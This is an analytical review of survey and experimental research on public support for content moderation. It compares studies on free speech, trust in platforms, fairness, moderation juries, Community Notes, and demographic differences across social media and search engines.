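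The team also asked people to place their ideal platform on a scale from 0 (moderation has made feeds completely free of misinformation and fake news) to 10 (users can post anything without restrictions). Most people in every country leaned towards the moderated end. The United States had the largest group at the unrestricted end, followed by Brazil and South Africa, although average support for protection from misinformation was fairly high in Brazil and South Africa.

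This question makes moderation look better than it is, because it describes a platform with no misinformation at all and doesn't mention true posts removed by mistake. The universities' press releases also describe the moderated end as free of "hate or misinformation", but the wording that Theocharis and colleagues published mentions only misinformation and fake news. The answers show that most people dislike misinformation more than they value unrestricted posting, but not how many wrongly removed posts they would accept in exchange for less misinformation.

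Countries with similar views on removal may still differ on who should be in charge. Overall, 35% of respondents said platforms should be mainly responsible for a safe environment on social media, 31% said citizens and 30% said governments. The French were the most supportive of hard moderation, but only 29% gave the main responsibility to platforms, while 37% gave it to government, compared with 14% in Slovakia. Swedes were the most likely to choose citizens (39%), which fits their preference for free speech.

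Resignation to abuse doesn't seem to fully explain low demand for moderation either. Theocharis warned in the Munich release that people are getting used to abuse, as 59% of respondents considered rudeness, intolerance or hate unavoidable on social media. Yet South Africans were among the most supportive of hard moderation, although 81% of them expect aggressive comments when they give their views online. Americans were the least supportive, and nearly as many of them (73%) expect such comments.

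### Harm to other people

Whether people favour free speech or harm prevention presumably depends on how much harm they think speech does, and to whom. In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed that people think media messages influence others more than themselves. Researchers call this the third-person effect, a term that covers both the perception and the behaviour that follows from it, such as supporting censorship to protect other people.

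Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, tested both parts in a survey of 984 US adults in late 2022. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far seeing hate speech, violent content, and sexually explicit content each has "a powerful influence" on their own attitudes and behaviour, and then on other people's. They also said whether platforms should remove each type of content for everyone.

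| Content | Influence on self | Influence on others | Support platform removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3.9 | 5.3 | 73% |
| Violent | 3.8 | 5.2 | 73% |
| Sexually explicit | 3.6 | 5.0 | 66% |

The perception appeared for all three kinds of content, with a gap of about 1.4 points for each. The more influence people thought the content had on others, the more they supported removing it. Jhaver and Zhang measured this relationship in standard deviations, which show how widely answers are spread. After adjusting for party, age and other traits, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived influence on others was associated with an increase in support for removal of 0.48 standard deviations for hate speech, 0.40 for violent content and 0.39 for sexual content.

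Belief in free speech had a much smaller association, with a coefficient of −0.10 for hate speech and close to zero for the other two. This seems to contradict the ten-country survey, in which values had one of their largest effects in the United States.

Much of the difference between the results comes from how the studies measured support for free speech. Jhaver and Zhang asked participants whether they supported the First Amendment, whether free expression is essential to democracy, and two similar questions. Most Americans agree with such statements, and the average was 5.4 out of 7. Participants could agree without giving anything up, whereas the ten-country survey made people trade free speech against harm. Its scale therefore probably captured some of what Jhaver and Zhang measured separately as influence on others. Someone may choose the "harm" end because they value free speech less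 than other people do, or because they think hateful posts do more damage.

Jhaver and Zhang didn't measure the actual effects of content, so their claim that the public supports moderation partly because it "overestimates" the effects on others goes too far. On average, participants thought others were more influenced than they were themselves. They can't all be right, but they may be underestimating the influence on themselves rather than overestimating the influence on others. The regressions also used only perceived influence on others, not the gap between others and self, so a participant who thought hate speech affected everyone, themselves included, counted the same as one who thought it affected only other people. The study therefore shows that people who think content is influential want it removed, which is less surprising than the full third-person effect. People who already want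 a ban may also exaggerate the danger to justify it.

Riedl, Whipple and Wallace (2021), in *Antecedents of support for social media content moderation and platform regulation*, found a similar pattern in their spring 2019 survey, which also showed no link between party and support for moderation. Participants thought social media content harmed others more than themselves (a "third-person perception"), and those who saw more harm to others were more supportive of moderation. But they also cite research on fake news by Jang and Kim, in which people with a stronger third-person perception were less supportive of regulation. People who think they can spot a falsehood may conclude that others should learn to do the same, so the pattern for hate speech may not carry over to misleading content.

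### Filters for everyone or for oneself

A platform can also let users set their own filters, and Jhaver and Zhang found that 70% to 73% of participants supported this for each kind of content. People who believed more strongly in free speech were more supportive of these filters. They seem to distinguish between a right to speak and a right to be heard. A personal filter hides a post from the user who set it but leaves it up for everyone else.

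When participants had to choose between personal filters and platform removal, 52% preferred filters for hate speech, 52% for violent content and 55% for sexual content. Given the sample size, only the figure for sexual content is clearly above half. The figures also include people who want no moderation, because the filter had a "no moderation" setting and choosing the filter was the only way to reject removal.

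The odds of preferring personal filters for hate speech were 2.7 times as high among people with above-average support for free speech as among the rest. Each extra point of perceived influence on others multiplied those odds by 0.735. If 70% of people who rate the influence at 3 prefer personal filters, the model implies that about 48% of otherwise similar people who rate it at 6 do.

Jhaver and Zhang suggest that platforms could remove less of the borderline content and offer better filters instead. This would work better for posts that mainly upset the people who read them, such as crude jokes, than for threats or for false rumours that people without the filter could still see and believe.

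## Does support depend on trusting the platform?

Many people who doubt that social media companies will make good decisions still want them to moderate content, and would rather leave the rules to them than to governments. Support for a particular measure is closely linked to whether people think it is fair, though some may call a measure fair simply because they like it.

### Distrusted, but preferred to governments

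Knight Foundation's *Free Expression, Harmful Speech and Censorship in a Digital World* (2020) reports that 84% of Americans trusted social media companies "not much" or "not at all" to make the right decisions about what people can post. Yet 55% wanted the companies to set the rules without government involvement, while 44% wanted government to set limits. And 54% thought the companies were not tough enough.

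An older Pew survey found the same pattern for offensive content. According to Benton Institute's *US public has little confidence in social media companies to determine offensive*, 66% of adults said companies have a responsibility to remove it, but only 31% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in them to decide what is offensive. At least 35% therefore held companies responsible for a job they had little confidence in them to do. People have similar doubts about labels, although labels are the most popular measure. According to TheWrap's *Nearly 75% of Americans Believe Twitter, Facebook Censor Posts Based on Political*, two-thirds had little or no confidence in companies in 2020 to decide which posts to label as misleading. In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that most conservative Republicans had none at all.

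These answers are less contradictory than they look. People can think a platform should moderate content without expecting it to do so well. Someone choosing between a company and a government may also distrust both and pick the one they distrust less.

People outside the United States also prefer companies to governments as the ones responsible for moderation. Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports a 2024 survey in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Brazil, Argentina, Japan and South Korea. Respondents chose whether platforms or the national government "should have greater responsibility for policies or guidance" on what content to allow. In every country, between 51% and 70% chose the platforms, whether the question was about social media, search engines, video sites or messaging apps. People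 on the left were more open to government involvement, but most still chose platforms. People who said social media had affected them badly were only slightly more in favour of government.

Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT were the exception. In the UK, 50% wanted government to have greater responsibility for these tools, and in the United States and Germany slightly more people chose government than the companies. People who were more positive about new technologies were more willing to leave the rules to AI companies. People's attitudes to a company's products may affect how much they want government to intervene, even though bad experiences of social media made little difference.

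The word "responsibility" makes the main result hard to interpret, because it can mean either power or blame. Someone who blames Facebook for spreading lies may say it should have "greater responsibility" because it should fix a problem it caused. Clear majorities in all eight countries also wanted platforms "held responsible" for showing false information that users post. For social media, 80% of people on the left and 65% on the right wanted this. But holding a platform responsible doesn't necessarily mean letting people sue it. In Knight Foundation's March 2020 survey, only 31% of Americans wanted to change the law so that people could sue companies over harmful posts by users. Three months earlier, 54% had favoured such lawsuits in response to a similar question, which suggests that many people had no firm opinion.

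The Reuters Institute's question also offered only two authorities to choose from. The ten-country survey on hateful posts included citizens as an option, and only 35% chose platforms. The questions differ in other ways, but the majority for platforms in the Reuters Institute's results probably depends partly on the lack of a third choice.

Opinions of social media have worsened since some of these surveys. In *Americans Are Negative About Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*, Fagan (2026) reports that 64% of Americans think social media is harming their democracy, and that attitudes in many other countries are significantly more negative than before. St. Aubin reports that in June 2026, only 22% of Americans thought social media companies had about the right amount of power in politics. These figures don't show whether the preference for platforms over governments has weakened.

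### Trust in what?

"Trust" can refer to several beliefs. Users may believe most of what they read on a platform, which is trust in its content (or, for a search engine, in its results). They may expect the company to make good decisions, which is trust in the company. They may believe that neither advertisers nor politicians influence those decisions, which is perceived independence. Or they may think that labelling a false post "misleading" is a reasonable way to treat the person who posted it, which is perceived fairness.

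Sam can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. He might think the company is greedy and its feed is full of rubbish, yet consider the label fair because Dana's post is still up and readers can make up their own minds. Or he might trust the company's motives but think banning Dana for a first mistake would be unfair.

### Fairness, effectiveness and intrusiveness

In *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness*, King, Phillips and Carley (2026) compared several possible reasons for supporting a measure against misinformation. They recruited 1,010 Americans who used social media at least weekly and showed each of them eight of ten measures. A randomly chosen half read that platforms would carry out the measures. The rest read that government would, in most cases by requiring platforms to act. Whoever carried out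 the measure would also decide what counted as misinformation.

Participants rated their support for each measure from 1 to 5, then how fair, effective and intrusive they thought it was. These are the measures, from the most to the least supported:

1. Notify users that they have posted misinformation.
2. Label the posts publicly, with information from verified sources.
3. Fact-check all advertising.
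4. Invest in teaching people to detect misinformation.
5. Release data and research about misinformation regularly.
6. Remove the posts.
7. Downgrade the posts.
8. Invest in local news media.
9. Permanently ban users who repeatedly post misinformation.
10. Briefly delay users who try to share something they have barely looked at.

Labels and notices had the most support, as in most other studies. Removal had slightly more support than downgrading, the reverse of the order in the search engine survey and in Atreja and colleagues' study of news articles. Support for removal may have been higher because the description said the posts were "verified to contain misinformation", which left less reason to fear removing something true.

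King and colleagues then estimated how support varied with the other ratings. For measures carried out by platforms, their model is:

Support = 0.586 + 0.624*F* + 0.302*E* − 0.065*I*

*F*, *E* and *I* are the ratings for fairness, effectiveness and intrusiveness. For measures carried out by government, it becomes:

Support = 0.709 + 0.544*F* + 0.379*E* − 0.101*I*

A marginal effect is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-point change in one predictor while the others stay the same. For fairness, the marginal effect on support is 0.624 for platforms and 0.544 for government. About half of the participants were in each group, so the average marginal effect is 0.584. If a rating is one point higher for fairness and otherwise the same, the model predicts support 0.584 points higher on the five-point scale, which doesn't mean that 58% more people would support the measure. The average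 marginal effect is 0.341 for effectiveness and −0.083 for intrusiveness.

If someone rates a platform's measure 3, the middle rating, for fairness, effectiveness and intrusiveness, the model predicts support of about 3.2, close to neutral. Raising fairness to 5 increases predicted support to 4.4, above "somewhat support". Raising effectiveness to 5 instead gives 3.8, while lowering intrusiveness to 1 gives only 3.3.

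If someone gives a government measure the same middle ratings, predicted support is again about 3.2. But participants supported the same measures less overall when government carried them out, and considered them less fair, less effective and more intrusive. Adjusting for these ratings hides the difference in support, because the ratings are probably part of the reason for it.

However, the preference for platforms was modest. King and colleagues' overall test appears to treat each person's eight ratings as if they came from eight different people, which would make the difference look more certain than it is. When they tested the measures one at a time, only notifying users had clearly more support when platforms did it. The Reuters Institute's survey made respondents choose a side, so slight preferences counted as much as strong ones.

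### Do Republicans care more about fairness?

Republicans in the study supported the measures less than Democrats did, by 0.28 points after adjusting for ideology and other traits. They also rated the measures 0.28 points less fair and 0.19 points less effective. Multiplying these two differences by the average marginal effects of perceived fairness and effectiveness on support accounts for about 0.23 points of the 0.28-point gap (0.28 × 0.584 + 0.19 × 0.341 ≈ 0.23). This fits the idea that Republicans oppose moderation because they expect it to be unfair. King and colleagues cite a 2022 Pew poll in which about 70% of Republicans thought major technology companies favoured liberal views, while 22% of Democrats thought the companies favoured conservative ones.

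Fairness ratings were also slightly more closely linked to support among Republicans than among Democrats. Each extra point of fairness was associated with an increase in support that was 0.065 points larger among Republicans, a difference of about a tenth of the average marginal effect. Naming government as the implementer lowered predicted support by about 0.09 points more among Republicans, and 0.10 points more among independents, than among Democrats.

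Some of these party differences could be due to chance, because King and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and it tested many combinations at once. The difference for fairness is fairly convincing because the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared liberals with conservatives. But it is small, and both Democrats and Republicans supported measures mainly when they considered them fair.

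### Does fairness cause support?

The link between fairness and support is very strong. The three ratings, together with who carries out the measure, explain 76% of the variation in support, which is high for an opinion survey. But the same people rated fairness and support in the same sitting. Someone who already dislikes bans may call them unfair for that reason, and would then appear to oppose them because they are unfair.

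The ratings of the delay make this a serious possibility. Participants considered the delay the least fair of the ten measures, even though it censors nothing and applies to everyone who hasn't read what they are sharing. It is hard to see why they would find it less fair than a permanent ban, so some may have used the fairness question to complain that a delay is annoying.

Many participants thought bans would be relatively effective but still didn't support them. This suggests that they could separate whether a measure works from whether they want it, and weren't just repeating an overall opinion. It doesn't show that they separated fairness from approval equally well.

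The model also mixes differences between measures with differences between people. Some participants may approve of almost any action and give high ratings throughout, which would strengthen the link between fairness and support even if they never compared one measure with another. King and colleagues had planned a model that accounts for such habits, but it didn't produce a stable result, so they used a simpler one. They acknowledge that support may influence the ratings, and recommend experiments that vary fairness directly. One such experiment could give some participants a label with a right of appeal and others the same label without one.

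The participants were paid workers from Mechanical Turk, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans two to one, so the study is a poor guide to how many Americans support each measure. The sample's makeup probably matters less for the link between fairness and support, since that link was similar in both parties.

### Experts, juries and company heads

Researchers can't randomly assign people to believe that a company is fair, but they can vary who makes the decision. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,000 Americans whom YouGov selected to match the population. In the summer of 2023, each participant judged 20 possible "juries" that would decide whether to label online content "harmfully misleading".

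The options included experts, ordinary people, a computer algorithm, the head of the company ("e.g. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook") and a coin flip. Juries of ordinary people had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, and some required members to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Jurors of both kinds, expert and ordinary, either discussed the content or judged it separately.

Participants had to imagine that they disagreed with the decision. Pan and colleagues had found that agreement has a large effect on perceived legitimacy, and this instruction kept it constant. It also let the researchers test whether people accept a decision they disagree with, which is the part of legitimacy that matters most to a platform. For each jury, participants answered five questions adapted from Pan and colleagues' study, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

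| Who decides | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| 30 people representative of the nation, tested, with discussion | 4.2 |
| 30 people balanced by politics, tested, with discussion | 4.2 |
| Three experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three people balanced by politics | 3.6 |
| Three people representative of the nation | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
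| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

Members of the three-person juries in the table judged separately, and the non-experts among them took no test. Discussion raised the subject experts' score to about 4.3, slightly above the best juries of ordinary people. When participants had to choose between two juries, these options did about equally well. Increasing a jury of ordinary people from 3 members to 30 made it seem more legitimate, but increasing it from 30 to 3,000 did not make it seem any more so.

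The head of the company scored no higher than a coin flip. One of the five questions was about impartiality, and a coin has no political opinions or financial interests. Martel and colleagues don't report the answers separately, so a high rating for the coin's impartiality may have offset a low one for its competence. The result isn't a direct measure of trust in companies, because a company's policy team is different from its chief executive. But it helps explain how people can want platforms to be responsible for moderation and still distrust them. They may want the company to organise and pay for moderation while someone else decides what is misleading.

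Facebook's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, roughly follows this idea. In Knight Foundation's survey, 81% thought such boards were a good or very good idea. The share who preferred to have a board make the decisions, rather than the companies or government, rose from 46% to 65% after respondents considered some of the issues boards face. Respondents cared most about a board's transparency and diversity, closely followed by its independence, meaning who appoints its members. They cared less about whether it could force the company to obey.

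Republicans gave experts lower scores than Democrats did, but still rated them above a basic jury of three ordinary people. But Republicans rated the best juries of ordinary people above experts, while Democrats preferred the best expert panel and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans also generally thought ordinary jurors were more legitimate if they had passed the knowledge test. Martel and colleagues conclude that Republicans value expertise but have doubts about who the experts are, perhaps because they suspect political bias.

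Because the researchers assigned the juries at random, the juries' features must have caused the differences in ratings. But the score combines trust, fairness and the right to decide, so we can't tell from it whether experts rated higher because they seemed fairer or because they seemed more competent. Participants also never saw a real decision, and people who accept an expert panel in theory may object more when it labels their own post.

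### Fact-checkers or Community Notes?

Americans prefer professional fact-checkers to a system run by users, but many would like both. Boston University surveyed 1,003 adults in January 2025, just after Meta announced its switch to Community Notes. *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info by social media* (Boston University, 2025) reports that 63% accepted independent fact-checkers checking unverified posts on public health, including 73% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, while 48% accepted community notes.

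Most of that gap reflects indecision. Only 19% of respondents found community notes unacceptable, compared with 16% for fact-checkers, and a third were neutral on the notes. Many had probably never seen a note, since Meta hadn't introduced them yet.

*We need content moderation*, an opinion piece in The Hill by David Rand and Cameron Martel, reports another survey from the same month. Of nearly 1,000 Americans, 39% wanted platforms to rely only on independent fact-checkers, 8% only on users, and 40% on both. Even among Republicans, only 11% wanted users alone. Rand and Martel, who both worked on the jury study, argue that Meta is out of step with public opinion, and these figures support that claim as far as Meta's dropping of fact-checkers is concerned. But 48% wanted users to have some role, so the survey doesn't show that the public rejects Community Notes as such.

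Rand and Martel also suggest that confidence in Meta's moderation may fall, because participants in the jury study rated users as less legitimate than fact-checkers. That comparison is less relevant than it seems, because Community Notes has far more contributors than a three-person jury and requires agreement between people who usually disagree. In these respects it resembles the larger and politically balanced juries, which participants rated as much more legitimate, although its contributors take no knowledge test.

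Reactions to actual notes are more favourable. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. Each group saw the misleading posts with either no fact-check, a short flag from experts, a short flag from the community, or a community note explaining what was wrong. Participants rated how trustworthy each fact-check was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

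On average, people trusted community notes with an explanation more than expert flags without one (0.63 against 0.59). When neither gave a reason, they trusted expert flags slightly more than community flags (0.59 against 0.57). Biden supporters rated notes higher than Trump supporters did (0.68 against 0.58), but both groups preferred them to expert flags. The advantage of notes over expert flags was smallest when Trump supporters saw a note on a false post that suited their own side.

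Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that the explanation matters more than the source. This is plausible, but no group saw an explanation written by experts, which people might have trusted even more. The experiment also used only notes that X's users had rated as helpful, and most proposed notes never reach that standard. Users find a note more helpful when it cites unbiased sources, according to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*.

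### Which kind of trust predicts support?

Perceived fairness has the strongest recorded link with support for moderating misinformation on social media, though it also overlaps most with approval. For search engines, trust in the results mainly predicted support for labels, while perceived independence predicted support for removal. None of the social media studies here measured all four beliefs in the same people, so they can't show whether the link with fairness would be as strong after adjusting for independence or trust in the company.

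The evidence on whether support depends on trust in the company is weaker than the number of polls suggests. Polls show that distrust is common, but most don't report whether people who distrust companies are more likely to oppose moderation. In the older Pew survey, 66% thought companies should remove offensive content and 31% had confidence in them to identify it. We would see these totals if support were 66% among people with and without confidence, but also if it were 100% among those with confidence and 51% among the rest.

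Trust in content can also change separately from opinions about companies. Eddy (2026), in *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past*, reports that trust in information from social media was virtually unchanged from a year earlier, while trust in news organisations rose. Trust in the technology itself is low. Verasight's *Trust in AI to fight online misinformation remains low* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to identify misinformation and prevent its spread.

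Moderation can also affect trust, which complicates any link between trust and support. *Automated Comment Moderation Enhances Social Media Advertising Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with about 1,170 participants on comments under advertisements. Average trust in the platform was 50.3 when it moderated the comments and 45.9 when it did not. Varying the platform's transparency made no detectable difference to trust. The effect of moderation was small, and comments under an advertisement are less contentious than political posts. But people who already want moderation may come to trust a platform more when they see it moderating, in which case their support would explain their trust rather than the reverse.

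## Do age, sex, race, education or experience online matter?

Women tend to want somewhat more moderation than men, and older people somewhat more than younger people. Results for race depend on the measure, and results for education are inconsistent. Most of these differences are small compared with the 35-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on removing false headlines.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed Americans' judgments of online comments. In *Youth Trust in Social Media Companies and Expectations of Justice*, Schoenebeck, Scott and colleagues (2021) asked young Americans what should happen after someone harasses them.

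| Study | Content and measure | Women | Race | Older people | More educated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urman and colleagues | Search results; six combinations | More support for downgrading offensive results | Non-White people: more support for removing offensive results | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| King and colleagues | Misinformation; average of ten measures | More support | Not in the model | Slightly more support | No clear difference |
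| Chen and Lee | Toxic comments; removal | More support | Black, Asian and Hispanic people: more support | More support, mainly from age 55 | No steady trend |
| Schoenebeck and colleagues | Harassment; deleted posts and bans | More support for deletion | Black and Asian people: less support for bans | Ages 14–24 only | Not tested |
| Riedl and colleagues | Social media moderation in general | No difference | No difference | More support | More support |

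In King and colleagues' survey, men's support was 0.19 points lower than women's on the five-point scale. Men also considered the measures less fair, less effective and more intrusive. Combined with the survey's average marginal effects, those differences account for about 0.15 of the 0.19 points, so men and women who rate a measure the same on these three counts probably support it about equally. Sex may also matter more in some groups than in others, as Pew Research Center's *Younger Republican men less likely to see need to remove offensive content* (2019) suggests.

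The youngest and oldest age brackets in that survey differed by about 0.2 points. This difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for politics and other traits, perhaps because older participants were more conservative. A difference by education appeared in the simple comparison but disappeared after adjustment. Riedl and colleagues found that educated people were more supportive, which Urman and colleagues suggest may be because that study asked broad questions about moderation.

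### Who wants toxic comments removed?

Chen and Lee used an existing dataset in which 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk judged 107,260 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. They excluded people with missing details and the few non-binary respondents, leaving 16,221 people and 102,463 comments. About five respondents rated each comment's toxicity from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), then said that it should stay up, that it should come down, or that it "depends on the context". Respondents wanted removal in only 15% of ratings, even though the dataset was built to include many comments likely to seem toxic.

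The analysis compared people who had judged the same comment. Women had a 33% chance of wanting it removed, compared with 30% for men. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents had a 33% chance, compared with 31% for others. These percentages are well above 15% because the method had to exclude comments on which respondents all agreed, which were more than half of the total. The gaps would be smaller across all comments.

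Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents all wanted more content removed than White respondents, but the paper is inconsistent about which group wanted the most removed. Its text gives 39% for Asian, 35% for Black and 33% for Hispanic respondents. In the regression behind those figures, Black respondents rank first, with 1.6 times the odds of White respondents, followed by Asian (1.3) and Hispanic respondents (1.2).

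Only some of the groups that wanted more comments removed also rated the comments as more toxic. Black and LGB respondents rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic than White and non-LGB respondents did. Women and Asian respondents wanted more removed than men and White respondents did, but rated the comments very slightly less toxic.

Chen and Lee also estimated how each group's demand for removal changed with its own toxicity ratings. The table shows their coefficients as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the first group was more likely to want removal.

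| Groups compared | Comment rated 0 | Comment rated 2 | Comment rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Asian and White | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Black and White | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| LGB and non-LGB | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Black and LGB respondents were thus less likely to want removal of the comments they considered most toxic. They may be more wary of removal, or more used to severe abuse. Careless answers could also weaken the link between toxicity ratings and support for removal, and a few careless respondents distort a small group's results more than a large group's. But Asian respondents were an even smaller group, and their demand for removal rose especially steeply with toxicity.

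Liberals had about 0.75 times conservatives' odds of wanting a comment removed, the opposite of the usual result. Conservatives rated the comments about 0.2 points more toxic than liberals did, and the political gap disappeared after adjusting for those ratings. Respondents were judging individual comments, many of them presumably just crude, without any mention of a company's power to censor. Conservatives may therefore oppose moderation as a policy but still have little tolerance for nasty comments.

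### Who would be left exposed?

Platforms train classifiers on human judgments, so who supplies those judgments could affect whom the software protects. Chen and Lee tested this with a simulation. In each of 2,000 runs, they drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix. For every comment that anyone on the team had rated, they used the decision of one of those raters, chosen at random.

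They then measured how much moderation would reduce the toxicity each group perceives. For example, if women's ratings averaged 1.00 for all the comments and 0.85 for those left up, the reduction for women would be 15%. As the share of men on the moderation team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With a team matched to Reddit's moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men, the reduction was 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. With a team matched to the US population, the reduction was larger for women, at 17.5% compared with 14.9% for men.

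Proportional representation did not protect everyone equally. In all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee simulated, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, at 10.6% to 13.5%. The reduction for LGB users was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for others. LGB users matched others only when about 40% of the team was LGB. When three of five moderators had to agree on a removal, LGB users needed a team that was about 70% LGB to match others, and Black users needed one that was about 60% Black to match White users.

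The simulation probably exaggerates how well people protect their own group. Fewer than half of the comments had any rating from a Black respondent, and about three-quarters of those had only one. If the simulation picks that respondent as the moderator, the same person supplies both the removal decision and the measure of how toxic Black users find the comment. The two will tend to agree for that reason alone, and this overlap becomes more common as the Black share of the team grows.

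Chen and Lee's tests with several moderators partly avoid this problem by estimating decisions for people who had not rated a comment, and the same pattern appeared. But the researchers calibrated those estimates against the same sparse ratings, so some of the problem may remain. Sparse ratings can't fully explain why Black users fared worst, since Asian and Hispanic respondents had rated even fewer comments.

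The measure of protection also does not count mistaken removals, so a team that deletes many harmless comments along with the toxic ones can still score well. Chen and Lee cite research by Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2024) that found both software and users disproportionately flag posts about personal experiences of racism. Black users may therefore need protection from moderation as well as from abuse.

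### What young people want after harassment

Schoenebeck and colleagues surveyed 832 Americans aged 14 to 24 by text message in August 2019. The researchers asked them what would feel like a fair resolution if someone bullied or harassed them on social media. They suggested apologies, deleted posts, a ban and support from friends as possible answers, but respondents answered in their own words and could name several remedies.

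An apology was the most popular remedy, at 62%, while 30% wanted the post deleted and 24% wanted the harasser banned. Young women's odds of choosing deletion were about 1.8 times those of other respondents. If 25% of the others chose it, about 37% of otherwise similar young women would. The survey found no clear difference by sex in support for bans.

Urman and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that young women support moderation more than young men do. That reading is a little broad, because "deleted posts" could mean that the harasser, not the platform, decides to take the post down. The question also put respondents in the victim's place, whereas most surveys ask about posts aimed at someone else.

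The odds of choosing a ban were about half as high for Black respondents as for others, and a little more than half as high for Asian respondents. Black and Asian adults in Chen and Lee's data wanted more comments removed than White adults did, but a ban punishes a person as well as removing what they wrote. Someone who expects companies to punish people like them unfairly could reasonably want abuse taken down and still oppose bans. In the youth survey, 41% did not trust social media companies to reach a fair resolution, twice the share who did.

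### Does being a target of abuse explain these differences?

Urman and colleagues suggested that women and non-White people want more done about offensive content because they face more of it. The claim that they face more of it has some support. In a poll by the campaign group UltraViolet, women and LGBTQ+ people reported more harassment than their comparison groups. According to Tech Policy Press, a 2022 survey by Knight and Gallup found that women, especially Black women, were the most concerned about harmful speech, regardless of party.

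Neither result shows that abuse causes the concern, or that concern leads to support for removal. A direct test would record people's own experience of abuse, then check whether the gap in support between men and women shrinks when their experience is similar. Schoenebeck and colleagues did not include past harassment in their models, and Chen and Lee compared demographic groups rather than people who had and had not been targets of abuse. King and colleagues asked how often people saw misinformation and found no link with support, but seeing a false story is very different from being threatened.

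Being targeted online would need a large effect on people's views to explain even a small gap between groups. In Chen and Lee's study, women and men differed by three percentage points. If being targeted made someone 15 points more likely to want a comment removed, women would have to be 20 points more likely than men to have been targeted to account for that whole difference.

Experiencing abuse also can't explain all of these results in the same way. If it makes people more alert to toxicity, women should rate comments as more toxic than men do, but they don't. It might instead make people less tolerant of the toxicity they see. That fits women's answers but not those of Black and LGB respondents, who were less inclined than others to remove the worst comments.

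### People whose own posts were removed

People who have had a post removed seem more critical of moderation. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) reports a survey of Facebook users whose Arabic posts the platform had removed during the Palestine–Israel conflict. The vast majority called the decision biased and unfair. The researchers warn that surveying only users with deleted posts skews their sample towards people who feel Facebook treats them unfairly. The answers also concern particular decisions rather than moderation in general.

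In Appel and colleagues' survey, people who had lost a post were also less likely than others to want false headlines removed. Losing a post may turn people against removal, but people who already dislike removal may also be more willing to post things that break the rules. Surveying the same users before and after they lose a post would help separate these explanations.

### Do heavy users want more moderation or less?

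King and colleagues found that support rose by 0.054 points for each extra platform a person visited weekly. Someone who used seven platforms would be about 0.2 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person who used three. But in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis and colleagues found that heavy users were less likely to want hard moderation.

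The most plausible explanation for the difference is that the studies measured support for different kinds of moderation. King and colleagues averaged support for measures that mostly leave posts and accounts alone, while the ten-country finding concerns only hard moderation. Both results could hold if heavy users want more labels but fewer bans.

The content differed too. People who see false stories on several platforms may welcome help spotting them, while those who see insults all day may have stopped reacting to them. The number of platforms someone uses is also a poor measure of time spent online. A person who checks seven apps for five minutes each counts as a broader user than one who spends four hours a day on X, but the second has more chances to get used to abuse or have a post removed.

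King and colleagues suggest that familiarity with moderation makes people like it more, but they can't tell from their data because they didn't ask which measures people had encountered. People who like social media may also both join more platforms and think better of what platforms do. Their participants were all Americans, whereas the other survey covered ten countries. Analysing removal separately from labels in King and colleagues' data would be a simple first check on whether the two studies really disagree.

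## Do attitudes to search engines match attitudes to social media?

Attitudes to moderation look broadly similar for search engines and social media, at least in the United States. Conservatives want less of it on both, and people generally prefer labels to removal. But this comparison relies on separate surveys that asked different questions about different content.

Urman and colleagues initially doubted that findings about social media would apply to search engines, but later suggested that similar mechanisms drive support for and opposition to moderation on both. The table compares their results with those for social media.

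| Predictor | Search engines | Social media | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | Conservatives less supportive of five of six measures | Conservatives less supportive in most studies | Yes |
| Trust and perceived independence | More support for some measures | Distrust goes with opposition | Same direction, different questions |
| Sex and race | Differences for one measure each | Mixed, but women often more supportive | Partly |
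| Age and education | No clear link | Older people often more supportive; education inconsistent | Unclear |
| Free speech against harm | Not asked | Strong link | Unknown |
| Agreement with the decision | Not asked | Strong link with perceived legitimacy | Unknown |

Attitudes to search engines and social media match best in how they vary with ideology, and even the sizes of the political gaps are compatible. In Appel and colleagues' experiment, 69% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans would remove a false headline. Suppose the average Democrat is at 2.5 on the search survey's ideology scale and the average Republican is at 7.5. If 69% of Democrats supported removing misleading results, the search survey's model would predict Republican support of about 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 54%. The political gap could therefore be smaller for search than for social media,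 or about the same.

Offensive content looks like an exception. Ideology had no clear association with support for removing offensive search results, whereas in the ten-country survey, American support for hard moderation of a hateful post fell by 16 points from left to right. But the search estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of that size.

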